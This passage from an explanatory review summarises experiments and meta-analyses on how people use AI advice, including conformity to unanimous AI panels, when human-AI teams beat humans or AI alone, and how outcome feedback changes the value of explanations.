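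The gain from the extra advisors was small for the effort. Going from one AI to three gave each participant 100 more explanations to read across the 50 profiles and produced about two more right answers. Someone deciding whether to ask another AI, or to ask for another round, should compare the expected gain with her reading time. Participants couldn't choose how many AIs to consult, because they had to read every AI's advice and answer a question about it before continuing.

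People responded strongly to whether the AIs agreed. The table shows how they reacted to the majority's answer when there were three AIs.

| Task | Corrected a wrong first answer: all three agreed | Corrected a wrong first answer: two against one | Kept a right first answer: all three agreed | Kept a right first answer: two against one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 46% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 31% | 42% | 75% |
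| Dating | 59% | 37% | 32% | 65% |

When all three AIs contradicted a participant's correct answer about income, the participant abandoned it about 80% of the time. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute this partly to pressure to conform. Some participants said that repeated opinions felt pushy, or that they had to go along with the majority.

Much of the deference was reasonable, though, because people should follow a unanimous panel more readily than a split one. If three advisors are each right 70% of the time and make independent mistakes, they are right in 93% of the cases where they all agree. When they split two to one, the majority is right only 70% of the time, the same as a single advisor. But the decision trees had all learned from the same 500 examples, so their mistakes probably overlapped, which would make their unanimous answers less reliable than the 93% figure suggests.

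Participants advised by five AIs were less likely to change their predictions when even one AI disagreed with the rest. When all five contradicted a participant's prediction about reoffending, participants switched 67% of the time, compared with 38% when four did. When the AIs split three to two, advice did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks, and confidence fell on two of them. A three-to-two split among independent advisors should still be as informative as one advisor's opinion, because two opinions on each side cancel out. Participants may have found the disagreement confusing, as the researchers suggest, or the AIs may have split on cases where none of them had useful evidence.

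An internist could use a second chatbot to check the first, especially if she treats a disagreement as a reason to examine the patient again. Agreement is harder to interpret, because two chatbots from different companies were probably trained on many of the same texts and could make the same mistake in different words.

Tsuchiya and Baba also gave three AIs names, photographs of faces and a conversational style. This did not significantly change accuracy or how often people followed the advice.

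### Do people and AI do better together?

Many experiments on AI advice, including the shape-counting study, lack a group working without AI. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It covers work published between January 2020 and June 2023, so it now mainly describes how people worked with earlier systems.

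People working with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64), but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Hedges' *g* expresses the difference between two groups in units of standard deviation, a measure of how much results vary.

These results are compatible. In the ten-patient example, the AI's help raised the internist's score from five right answers to six, the same as the AI's own. If she had averaged five and a half, she would have benefited from the AI and still scored lower than the AI alone.

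An accountable person may need both comparisons. If a doctor has to sign the diagnosis anyway, comparing people who use the AI with people alone shows whether consulting it is worthwhile. Comparing them with whichever does better alone, the people or the AI, shows whether her involvement makes the diagnosis more accurate or only provides someone to hold responsible.

Results varied widely between experiments, and two features explained some of the variation.

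| Experiments in which | Combination compared with the better of the two alone (*g*) |
|---|---|
| people chose between set options | −0.27 |
| people created something, such as text | 0.19 |
| people alone were better than the AI | 0.46 |
| the AI alone was better than people | −0.54 |

Only 34 of the 370 results came from creative tasks, so the gain for creative work could be due to chance, but the difference between that gain and the loss for decisions was statistically significant. Song and colleagues' writing task did not follow this pattern, because GPT-4's own answers received higher ratings on average than the answers people wrote with its help.

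Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a plausible explanation for the last two rows in the table, which is that people who are better at a task are also better at recognising when to trust themselves. They cite experiments by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same design for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone again 73%, and the two together 90%.

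In the review, explanations and displays of the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average, and neither did the type of participant. The latter result is mildly reassuring for anyone who wants to apply crowd results to professionals, but it doesn't show that the two groups behave alike. The review did not examine accountability.

### The missing feedback

A later analysis suggests that these experiments underestimate how well people could perform. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the review. A typical experiment had one session of about 30 trials, and gave people no practice and no feedback on whether they were right. Only ten of the papers included a condition in which people learned the outcomes.

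The table shows how the combination of people and AI compared with the better of the two alone, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| | People did not learn outcomes | People learned outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| All experiments | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| Experiments where the AI explained its answers | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

Explanations were associated with clearly worse decisions when people had no way to find out whether the explained answers were right. When people did learn the outcomes, this loss disappeared, and decisions may have improved. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. This makes sense if people need outcomes to learn which explanations to believe.

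The evidence is still thin. The figure of 0.30 comes from 24 results, and none of the original studies randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, so the experiments with feedback may have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that vary feedback directly. Jones and colleagues did this with a chatbot, and their results are a reason for caution because feedback on a reliable advisor also made people more willing to abandon correct answers.

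The people counting shapes got feedback after every trial, which should have helped them learn how far to trust the AI. Noorani and colleagues don't report whether people relied on it differently by the twentieth picture. That comparison would have shown whether people in setting B learn to keep their right answers when the advisor often drops them.

### What might change with stronger AI

People in these studies moved towards what the AI showed them, whether it was right or wrong. Participants who counted shapes lost right answers when the AI omitted them, and the Japanese participants gave up right answers when three AIs disagreed with them. This effect doesn't depend on the AI being weak. A person who has seen an AI succeed many times has more reason to follow it, so when a very good advisor does make a rare omission, it might be more likely to mislead her than the 35% in setting A.

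Asking for more AI input also did little by itself. Suggested messages led to more useful replies but not clearly better answers, and five AIs did not do significantly better than one. Stronger models would not necessarily change this, because another reply helps only if the person can use something in it.

Other results depend more on the technology. The researchers deliberately weakened the shape-counting AI by degrading its pictures, so its error rates can't be used to estimate how well a current model would count. The suggested messages partly made up for GPT-4's misunderstandings, such as when it missed that "this problem" meant the customer's question. Newer models probably need less help of this kind. But a better model may not be much better at predicting whether a defendant will reoffend from only eight facts about them.

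The most important change is that people working alone beat the AI on fewer tasks as models improve. The gains that Vaccaro and colleagues found came from those tasks. Where the AI is better, a person adds accuracy only if she corrects more errors than she introduces. Suppose an AI diagnoses 95 of 100 patients correctly. If an internist corrects three of its five errors but wrongly overrules it in four of the other 95 cases, 94 patients get the correct diagnosis, one fewer than with the AI alone.
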